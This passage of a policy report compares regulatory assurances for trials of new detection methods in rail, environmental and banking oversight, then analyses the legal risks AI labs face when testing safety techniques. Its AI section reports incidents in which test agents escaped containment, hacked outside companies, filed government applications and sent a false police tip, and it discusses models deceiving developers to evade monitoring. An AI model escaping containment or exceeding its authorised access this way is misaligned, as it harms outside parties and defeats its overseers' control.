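The FRA approved these trials readily at first and then stopped. In 2022 it refused to let BNSF extend its reduced inspections to more of its network. The FRA said that an advisory committee was working out how to fit the technology into the regulations, and that "short-circuiting this evaluation process" for individual railways was not in the public interest. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that BNSF would have had to keep the full schedule of visual inspections alongside the automated ones.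 FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* reports that the FRA also refused requests from two other large railways, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, and later proposed a rule meant to ensure that automated inspection did not eliminate jobs.

BNSF challenged the FRA's refusal in court. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2023), the Fifth Circuit agreed that the refusal was arbitrary and sent the matter back to the FRA for a fuller explanation. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2023), then under Republican control, complained that the FRA had begun denying waivers "suddenly and without any valid safety reason" under President Biden. In June 2023 the FRA gave the court three reasons for its refusal. They did not persuade the court, which ruled for BNSF again in June 2024 and ordered the FRA to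 allow the expansion.

The policy changed again under the next administration. On 5 December 2025 the FRA approved a five-year waiver that lets railways nationwide expand automated inspection and carry out fewer visual inspections (Lassen, 2025, *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections (updated)*). The trade association for the large railways had asked for it that April. The FRA describes the waiver as a field test that makes only minor changes to the inspections people carry out (AASHTO Journal, *FRA Waiver for Automated Track Inspection Technology*). BNSF asked for six more months under its own waiver from January 2026.

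Railways therefore began 2026 with broader permission than ever before, but policy had changed direction three times in about four years. A railway that had relied on a waiver to reassign its inspectors would have had good reason to worry each time.

### Whether the old safeguard stayed in place

The four trials differ most in how much the public depended on the new method while it was still on trial.

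| Trial | Old safeguard during the trial | What would happen if the new method missed a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data | Fully in place | Pilots' reports and FAA inspections could still find it |
| Drug sensors | Fully in place | The approved laboratory tests would still decide whether to release the batch |
| Nuclear fire safety | In place, but with some violations left behind temporary measures | The existing fire programme would still apply, with less margin where it had violations |
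| Track inspection | Reduced | The fault could remain until the next, less frequent visual inspection |

In aviation and medicines, the new method only added information, so passengers and patients would have been as safe as before even if it had failed completely. The FAA and the FDA could therefore make generous promises about what a trial revealed without weakening existing protections.

The nuclear plants fell in between. The NRC required them to maintain their approved fire programmes in full and continued to inspect them. But it let them postpone permanent repairs, so the temporary measures mattered more each time it extended the deadline.

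The purpose of the railway waiver was to reduce visual inspections, the old safeguard. This made the trial riskier, and helps to explain why it led to a union campaign and two court judgments when the FDA's guidance caused no comparable dispute. The FRA's preferred alternative, keeping every visual inspection, could have shown which defects the lasers found and the inspectors missed, but not how a railway would perform with fewer visual inspections. To learn that, the FRA had to let a railway make fewer of them on some routes, chosen and limited to keep the risk small.

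## Do assurances speed up better practice or weaken it?

No study appears to have directly tested whether assurances lead firms to adopt better detectors, or whether the public is safer when they do. The nearest evidence comes from US environmental law. Since the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and many states have offered lighter treatment to companies that look for their own violations. Plants that accepted the federal offer later had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than similar plants, but the improvement was clear only among those with clean records. Studies of the state laws have produced conflicting results.

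### What a good test would need

Suppose bank supervisors give an assurance to half of a group of similar banks. Over the next two years, the share testing a new detector rises from 20% to 50% among banks with the assurance, and from 20% to 40% among the rest (invented figures). The assurance can explain only 10 of the first group's 30 percentage points, because the share rose by 20 points among banks without it. A researcher who looked only at the first group would credit the assurance with all 30.

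This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assurance. The assumption is most likely to hold if supervisors choose at random which banks receive it. If banks have to apply, the applicants are probably the ones that already wanted to run a test.

The researcher would also have to measure safety, because a bank can install a new detector and still let more launderers through. The same outside team could search a random sample of each bank's payments before and after. This would be fairer than counting the violations each bank finds, because a better detector finds more of them and a bank that stops looking finds none.

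Environmental researchers have had much less data. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, wanted to measure how EPA's policy affected auditing, disclosure and compliance, but could get suitable data only on compliance. Companies did not have to tell EPA that they were auditing, and EPA had to publish disclosures only after settling the case. EPA's office for six Midwestern states listed 31 disclosures on its website, but only seven of them were in the national file.

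### Bank surveys and the British sandbox

Surveys of banks come closest to measuring whether the 2018 joint statement sped up the adoption of new techniques. In 2021 ACAMS, an association of financial-crime specialists, worked with the software company SAS and the consultancy KPMG to survey its members. Of those who responded, 57% worked for institutions that had deployed AI or machine learning against money laundering, were piloting it or planned to introduce it within 18 months. The figure combines current use with pilots and plans, and SAS sells this kind of software.

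Even a perfect survey, repeated every year to 2026, could not isolate the effect of the joint statement. The agencies addressed it to every bank they supervised on the same day, so no group of US banks went without it. Over the same years the software improved, Congress passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act and supervisors twice changed their guidance on model risk. Banks also had their own reason to adopt machine learning, because they wanted to spend less on investigating false alerts. Any of these could have increased adoption. Foreign banks would make a poor comparison group, because several foreign regulators were encouraging the same technology.

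The sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is easier to study because firms entered it at different times. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli et al.) used those differences to compare firms that had entered with firms that had not. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering and were more likely to survive, which is reasonable evidence that a sandbox helps young companies attract investors. But the study did not measure whether their products were safe, and a large bank considering a parallel run does not need new investors. The regulator also chose which firms to admit and gave them advice, so the results cannot show how much its assurances about enforcement contributed.

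### The offer to companies that audit themselves

EPA issued its Audit Policy in December 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid most or all of the civil penalty. EPA may also choose not to recommend prosecution. The policy excludes repeated violations, criminal conduct and violations that cause serious harm. EPA also recovers any money the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that discloses a violation it found without an audit can still get a 75% reduction in its penalty.

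By 2001 half the states had policies of their own, which took three forms. Privilege laws let companies withhold audit reports from the authorities. Immunity laws remove penalties for violations that a company finds in an audit and discloses. Self-disclosure policies reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations, generally whether or not they have run an audit. Companies can still use such policies, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) told clients in March.

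Like an assurance about a bank's trial, these policies protect what a company finds when it looks. But an environmental audit usually checks a plant against known rules by familiar methods, so its results are weak evidence of how quickly firms adopt new technology.

### Whether companies audited more

The state laws may have had little effect on auditing. Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, studied plants owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They modelled each company's decision to audit together with its plants' compliance with the Clean Air Act, because companies that choose to audit may differ from those that don't. Neither privilege nor immunity had a statistically significant effect on auditing. Companies were more likely to audit if they were large, if regulators had inspected them or if they faced heavier liability for cleaning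 up contaminated sites.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the study measured auditing by surveying parent companies. A national company might run one audit programme for plants in 30 states, only some of which had protective laws. The study could then miss a real effect at individual plants. Still, the other findings suggest that companies audit when they expect somebody to check on them.

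To qualify for immunity in Michigan, a plant had to notify the state before it began an audit, which created a record of the plants that took up the offer. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2008), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance?*, found that larger plants and those under stricter rules were more likely to audit. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to audit, although they probably had the most violations to find. Because every plant in the state had the same offer, the data cannot show whether it increased auditing.

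A bank's decision to run a trial may also depend more on headquarters than on local conditions. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, examined 171 companies with more than one plant in Michigan. At 155 of them, either every plant filed an audit notice between 1998 and 2003 or none did. That could mean that headquarters usually decides, or that most plants never filed.

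### What companies disclosed

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the federal policy between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008). Some violations were serious, such as sending hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install pollution controls, but most were probably minor. Stafford describes a study in which Pfaff and Sanchirico compared disclosed violations with all violations from 1994 to 1999. The typical disclosure concerned something like a failure to send EPA a report. They measured severity by the fines before any discount and found that disclosed violations were less serious than those EPA had discovered itself.

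Companies may have disclosed trivial faults and kept quiet about serious ones. Or they may have found mostly trivial faults, which are more common, while EPA's inspectors went looking for serious ones. The disclosure figures are consistent with both explanations, which have very different implications for an assurance.

Toffel and Short also report that earlier research, including their own, found that disclosure was more common at facilities that regulators had recently scrutinised. This fits the evidence on auditing. A company gains little from a promise of leniency unless it thinks a penalty is likely, so the promise gives companies little incentive if the regulator rarely inspects them.

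### Whether they complied better afterwards

Stafford followed about 9,500 US facilities that produced or managed large quantities of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001. Her measure of non-compliance was whether inspectors found at least one violation at a facility during the year. Since they could find violations only where they went, she estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together. She then calculated both for a representative facility in New York under different combinations of policies:

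| Policies in force | Chance of inspection in a year | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal policy | 31% | 18% |
| Federal policy and state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Federal policy, state privilege and state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| All of these and a state self-disclosure policy | 22% | 12% |

The federal policy's apparent benefit, a fall from 21% to 18%, is unreliable. It combines several estimates, most of which, including the one for the policy itself, were not statistically significant. The policy also took effect nationwide at once, so Stafford could not compare facilities that had the offer with facilities that did not. A research summary published by EPA also reports that studies suggest the policy does not improve compliance rates.

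Her state results are more informative because states adopted the laws at different times. Privilege and self-disclosure policies were both associated with fewer violations, even though inspections became less likely. Immunity was associated with slightly more violations, but the estimate was only 1.5 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of any effect.

Part of the improvement may not be real. Stafford's measure left out violations that companies disclosed themselves, so a plant's record improved if it disclosed a violation that an inspector would otherwise have found. Privilege could also reduce the number of recorded violations, because inspectors who cannot read a plant's audits may miss more of them. Stafford's explanation is that plants with audits fix problems before they become violations. All three explanations could be partly right.

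Khanna and Widyawati reached the opposite conclusion about privilege. In their sample, plants that audited were more likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, but privilege laws were associated with significantly worse compliance. Immunity made no significant difference. The findings on privilege may conflict because states with weaker enforcement were more willing to pass privilege laws, in which case the weak enforcement would explain the worse compliance. The studies also covered different rules and plants. Khanna and Widyawati studied air rules at large companies' plants, while the other study examined waste rules at large waste producers.

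The benefits of auditing itself are also uncertain. In Michigan, Evans and colleagues found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules or the chance of an inspection. In their 2012 paper, they point out that Khanna and Widyawati looked at compliance in the same period as the audits, whereas the Michigan study looked at the longer term. An audit may help a plant for a year or two and then lose its effect. Such results can also be fragile, since the estimated benefit of auditing in the 2012 paper changed when the researchers allowed for how companies make decisions.

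### The study of accidental releases

Toffel and Short's study has the strongest design. They compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations to EPA with facilities that had not. Each comparison facility was in the same industry as a discloser and had an identical record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, and the data ran from two years before disclosure to five years after.

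The safety measure was the number of toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. This is a better measure than a count of violations because it tracks actual pollution and does not depend on an inspector's visit. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer such releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from a starting average of 1.7. Clean Air Act inspections of these facilities fell by 17%.

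The results varied with the facility's past record. Facilities with no citations in the year of disclosure or the two years before it had 23% fewer releases. For those with at least one citation, the estimated fall was 7%, which could easily have been chance. The evidence that the two groups differed is only suggestive, because a gap that large would arise about 6% of the time if there were no real difference. The difference in inspections was clearer. Inspectors visited disclosers with clean records 23% less often, but did not detectably change how often they visited the others.

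Even this study does not measure the effect of the assurance, because EPA offered its policy to every facility in both groups. The researchers compared facilities that used the policy with those that did not. A plant might hire a better safety manager who discloses old violations and repairs the tanks, and matching facilities on their past records would not reveal that change. Facilities also reported their own releases, and the definition of a release included those caused by floods, earthquakes and clean-up work, which no audit would prevent.

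The result is also unusual, because a review of voluntary environmental programmes cited by Toffel and Short concluded that participants did no better than non-participants. They argue that disclosure under the Audit Policy means more than joining most programmes because it requires more of a company, which has to maintain an audit system and admit to breaking the law. The published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports that disclosers improved both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance.

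If their argument is right, an unconditional assurance could defeat part of its purpose. Careless firms would accept it as readily as careful ones, so the regulator would learn nothing from who had accepted. Toffel and Short suggest admitting only firms with good records, as some US programmes do. That would be a serious drawback for detection trials, because a bank with a poor monitoring system may have the most to gain from a new one.

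### How assurances could weaken practice

Critics worry that a firm will neglect its existing safeguards once it expects leniency. There are no good measurements of how banks maintain their old detectors during a trial. Stafford saw little basis in her hazardous-waste results for arguing that the federal and state policies had reduced compliance, although Khanna and Widyawati's finding on privilege suggests the opposite. Regulators can better address the worry by limiting the promise to what a trial reveals about the past, and by keeping the old safeguard fully in place where possible, as the flight-data and drug-sensor trials did.

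FinCEN's proposal to limit major action to significant or systemic failures would also give examiners less power to make banks fix smaller faults before they become systemic. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* (2026), a commentary written for banks, argues that monitoring programmes usually decline gradually, through thin staffing, weak controls and known problems that nobody fixes. By the time the failure is plainly systemic, launderers may have been moving money through the bank for years. A bank that ignored several comments from examiners on smaller faults would, however, find it harder to deny a systemic failure later.

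Trials can also go on for too long. Toffel and Short mention an agreement under which EPA protected livestock feedlots from enforcement while they took part in a study of their air emissions. This was very close to an assurance for a monitoring trial. In 2017 the agency's inspector general reported that, 11 years after the agreement, EPA still had no reliable method for estimating the farms' emissions. Regulators can extend a fixed end date, as they did repeatedly for nuclear plants, so it would be safer to make protection depend on progress. If the feedlots' protection had lapsed whenever the study missed a deadline, the industry would have had a reason to want it finished.

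The feedlot agreement also raises the suspicion that industries win relief by lobbying. An industry association can present a request for cheaper monitoring as a request to test better monitoring, and the railway waivers changed with the party in power. The suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss, because an industry would ask for relief whether or not the new method was good. Lobbying affects ordinary rules too. Outsiders can judge a trial more easily if the regulator offers every firm the same terms and publishes the results, including failures. A waiver deserves more suspicion if the only published evidence comes from the firms that hold it.

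A deeper disagreement concerns deterrence. Rechtschaffen (2000) describes a conflict between the states and EPA, which based its enforcement on deterrence. Stafford uses a simple model to illustrate both positions.

In an invented example, a plant can comply for $15,000. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that it will commit a violation, a 40% chance that inspectors will catch the violation, and a fine of $100,000 if they do. Its expected fine is 0.5 × 0.4 × $100,000, or $20,000, so it complies. The regulator then offers to settle any violation that the plant finds and discloses for $10,000, including the cost of putting it right. If an audit costs $4,000, the plant can stop complying, audit itself and disclose what it finds for an expected $4,000 + 0.5 × $10,000, or $9,000. This is less than the cost of complying, so the offer leads the plant to stop.

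But suppose compliance would cost a second plant $30,000. Before the offer, this plant risked the fine and corrected a violation only if inspectors caught it. After the offer, it too audits and discloses, so it corrects every violation it finds. Whether the policy does more good than harm depends on how many plants of each kind there are.

EPA reduces the danger by recovering whatever a company saved through its violation. This removes the profit from a deliberate violation, but a company that skimps on precautions can still gain whenever nothing goes wrong. Stafford adds that a regulator can inspect less often the companies that disclose violations and use the time on other firms, which would restore some of the lost deterrence. The fall in inspections that Toffel and Short measured is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that inspectors spent the saved time on worse offenders.

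An assurance may also keep information from people harmed by a violation. If a privilege law covers a plant's audit, neighbours who fell ill might be unable to prove what the company knew. Defenders reply that without privilege the company might never have run the audit, so the neighbours would have had no document to request. Khanna and Widyawati's finding that privilege did not significantly increase auditing weakens that defence. So does the fact that thousands of facilities disclosed violations to EPA even though it has consistently refused to grant privilege. Stafford, however, thought the state policies might have done more than the federal one because many of them included privilege. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that a regulator can attract disclosures without promising secrecy.

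### Promises that change nothing

Other critics have the opposite complaint, that a vague promise from headquarters makes no difference to the examiner who visits the firm. Compliance Alliance finds several terms in FinCEN's proposal imprecise, including "effective", "reasonably designed" and "promptly". It warns that discretion without objective standards can produce inconsistent supervision. Two banks might each test a new system alongside the old one and find that the old one had missed the same number of launderers, yet one examiner might praise the trial while the other criticised the old system.

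Toffel and Short heard something similar from EPA's staff. One inspector told them she would be less suspicious of a company that had disclosed a violation, but another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them elsewhere. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag". But the policy's administrators wanted to avoid any impression that EPA was picking on participants.

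Inspectors' conduct was more reassuring than some of their statements. EPA had never promised fewer inspections to companies that disclosed, and had formally stated that audits did not replace inspections. Yet inspections of these companies fell, at least for those with clean records. Staff can therefore be more or less generous than the written policy, and a firm has to learn which by watching how they treat other firms.

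Banks have little chance to see how examiners treat other banks' pilots, because examination reports are confidential. Supervisors could help by publishing how many pilots their examiners had reviewed since 2018, how many had exposed gaps in an existing system, and how many of those had led to criticism. If few had, publishing the figures would do more to persuade a cautious compliance officer than stronger wording in the next joint statement.

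### When each outcome is likely

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each outcome. "Moderate" means at least one study with a reasonable comparison group or a large sample followed over several years, and "weak" means individual cases, interviews or reasoning. No outcome has "strong" evidence, and all the moderate evidence comes from environmental audits rather than trials of new detectors.

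| Condition | Likely outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has a clean record and commits to continuing audits | Fewer accidents, and fewer inspections | Moderate |
| The firm has a poor record | Less auditing, and little or no improvement after disclosure | Moderate on who audits, weaker on improvement |
| The regulator lowers penalties but changes nothing else | Many disclosures, mostly minor, with little change in overall compliance | Moderate |
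| The law keeps audit findings secret | Compliance may improve or worsen | Conflicting |
| Firms expect regular inspections | More auditing and disclosure | Moderate, but the link may not be causal |
| The old safeguard stays fully in place | Little harm if the new method fails | Weak, from aviation and medicines |
| The promise excuses present neglect or has no firm end | Weaker safeguards and slow trials | Weak, from models and individual cases |
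| Examiners interpret a vague promise for themselves | Uneven treatment, and little reason for a cautious firm to start a trial | Weak, from interviews and commentary |

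## What legal risks do AI labs run when they test new safety techniques?

AI labs have more freedom than banks to choose how they look for problems, because few AI rules require a particular detection method. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own practices and lets public bodies verify their claims.

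A lab that replaces one detector with another is therefore unlikely to break a rule about detectors, but it could break its own commitments. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the nonprofit evaluator METR, point out that SB 53 makes a lab's published framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For example, a lab might state in its framework that a particular monitor checks everything its AI agents do as they carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If the lab then switches that monitor off for a tenth of its agents to try a new one, it departs from its framework unless it amends it. Running the new monitor alongside the old one avoids this problem because the old one keeps working.

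Outsiders check whether labs follow their own frameworks. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed the claim.

Most of the legal risk, however, comes from what a test reveals or from what the lab does in running it.

### What labs found when they looked

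In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, KQED reports.

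*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The table lists some that became public, with details from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| Lab | What its model did during testing | How long disclosure took |
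|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website between May and August | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October |
| Google | Hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab | Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked |
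| OpenAI | Breached an Australian health statistics portal | OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering it |

OpenAI told the California Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint.

Like the bank in its parallel run, a lab that searches its old logs creates a dated record of what its earlier monitoring missed. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the false tip. A lab that tested a faster monitor on last summer's logs might produce evidence of several more delays like this.

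Hoefer notes that a candid incident report helps prevent the next incident but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the lab knew and when. The lab also cannot count on keeping the report private, because SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the authorities.

### When a lab must report a finding

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

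- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

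The last kind excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Without that exception, a lab could have to report behaviour it had set out to provoke.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office said that the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

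The statute largely supports them. Nobody died or was injured, and the harm was nowhere near catastrophic. The deception category is more debatable, since OpenAI was testing its models' hacking rather than their honesty. Even so, the state would have had to conclude that any deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The bill's author may have expected wider coverage, since his summary, published by the California State Senate, listed "major cyber-attacks" and loss of control among the incidents companies would have to report.

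For now, the high threshold lowers the legal risk of looking for escapes, because a lab could find dozens in its logs without having to report any to California. That could change, as GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

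New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both use essentially California's definition of an incident but allow only 72 hours to report one. In New York, a company must also report if it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). This matters for a trial because a new monitor produces many alerts that nobody has yet investigated. If an alert suggests that a model has seriously deceived the lab, staff may have only 72 hours to report it once that belief becomes reasonable. Like a bank, a lab would need enough people to investigate alerts before it started the trial.

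In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Most leading labs have signed a code of practice that sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

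| Law | What a lab must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 3% of yearly sales |

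Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack in the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the law. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably did not meet the definition of a reportable incident. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches in that definition, but the guidelines are not binding.

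No US federal law clearly requires labs to report such incidents. But on 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that it would not tolerate delays (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A week later, three federal agencies asked labs, in voluntary guidance, to preserve evidence, analyse root causes and write after-action reports.

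### What followed the disclosures

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office still judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

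The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the Commission was preparing them. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The companies could argue that the AI Act does not cover internal tests because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far.

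The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This assurance helps a lab, but much less than a promise not to investigate would. The attack was already public, so OpenAI's notification may not have caused the inquiry. OpenAI filed no formal report on a second incident, but the AI Office knew about it and contacted the company anyway, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

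California went further when its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

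The state's evidence includes a figure that OpenAI itself supplied, of more than 80 losses of control. A cautious lawyer at another lab might think it safer not to count such events. But in the same complaint, the state also faults OpenAI for missing signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, so a lab that did not look could face a similar accusation.

In November, four nonprofit groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), begins with the testing incidents. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over the harms of ChatGPT itself, accusing the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led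 Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

All these suits make a lab's public statements important to its decisions about testing. A lab might tell customers it closely monitors all its agents, then find in a trial that its monitor misses a third of serious violations. The statement may have been honest when the lab made it, but repeating it after the trial could be deceptive. The lab can reduce this risk by correcting the statement, though doing so would somewhat damage its reputation.

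### Tests that reach other people's computers

Labs test models' hacking abilities to learn what safeguards the models need. They may also test whether a capable model can get past a new monitor or test environment. If the model reaches an outside system, the lab may face claims under computer-misuse law.

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, no clearly responsible party can be identified. This defence is probably strongest for a first escape. A lab that repeated the test in the same environment, knowing agents had escaped before, would find it harder to call the result an accident, although foreseeing a break-in is not the same as intending one. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also covers some reckless acts that impair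 a computer, so a prosecutor would not always need to prove the lab meant to cause damage.

Civil claims are more likely, because negligence and public nuisance do not require intent to break in. California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". Eastland found that few precedents establish who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. A lab's lawyers therefore cannot say with much confidence how much isolation a test environment needs.

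Regulators also give labs somewhat conflicting signals about these tests. In its complaint, California criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards from models during experiments. Under the EU code of practice, however, evaluators may need versions of a model with minimal safeguards, because they can learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every request. The two positions are compatible if the lab contains the model well enough, but neither specifies how much containment is enough.

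### Tests for child sexual abuse material

A lab that releases an image generator needs to know whether users could make it produce child sexual abuse material. The obvious test is to prompt the model for such images and count how often it produces them. In many countries, the lab would commit a crime if the model produced any.

US federal law prohibits producing or possessing sexual images of real children and computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from them, with no general exemption for safety testing. The law on other synthetic images is less settled. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on material that was neither obscene nor made using real children, but a separate statute prohibits obscene images. A tester cannot know in advance which category a model's output will fall into. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children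 Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, a term that includes realistic AI images.

Labs can test indirectly, for example by checking whether a filter blocks a written request before the model generates anything. This shows how well the filter works on the requests testers thought of, but not what the model would produce if a request got through.

When the UK government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised testers carry out such checks, it said that criminal liability had prevented developers from doing so. In April 2024, several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to stress-test their models for this ability, but only "within the bounds of law".

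US law does not require online providers to search users' files for child sexual abuse material, but a provider that learns of apparent material must report it to a national clearing house. A lab that ran an improved classifier over old uploads could therefore suddenly have thousands of files to report. It would need people to review the matches, and it could be penalised if it knowingly and wilfully failed to report any.

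### Reading users' conversations

A lab might run a new classifier over several months of past conversations to find out whether people are using a chatbot to plan attacks or fraud. A larger and more varied sample makes the test better but intrudes more on people who have done nothing wrong.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data and limits a company's use of the data for purposes incompatible with the one for which it was collected. Detecting misuse may qualify as a legitimate interest, if users' rights do not outweigh it. A lab would also have to follow stricter rules on information about health, religion, politics and sex lives, all of which people discuss with chatbots. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

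US law is more permissive. Federal wiretap law generally allows a party to a conversation to record it, and a lab can argue that it is a party to conversations with its own chatbot. California requires the consent of everyone involved, which labs usually seek through their terms of service. A lab's legal position is weaker if it sends conversations to an outside company to test that company's detector, because users may not have agreed to that.

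A lab also has to consider what it will do with a test's results. Florida's suit cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by a man accused of a mass shooting at a university, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. If an experimental monitor flagged a similar conversation and nobody acted on it, a victim's family could use the alert to show that the lab was warned. Stored conversations can also become evidence in cases unrelated to safety. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright dispute with news publishers.

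### Working with competitors

A misuse detector trained on one lab's incidents may miss tactics that another lab has already seen. Labs could improve their detectors faster by sharing examples of misuse, testing each other's monitors or agreeing on a common test. But they are competitors, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Private plaintiffs who prove harm from a violation can recover three times their losses.

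The risk depends on what the labs share and what they agree to do. Exchanging technical descriptions of attacks is unlikely to affect prices or output. Exchanging release dates or costs is riskier, because that information could help rivals coordinate. An agreement not to release any model until it passes a shared test would be riskier than either, since it could delay products that customers want. A court would normally weigh that delay against the benefits to competition, and it might not count greater safety as one of those benefits.

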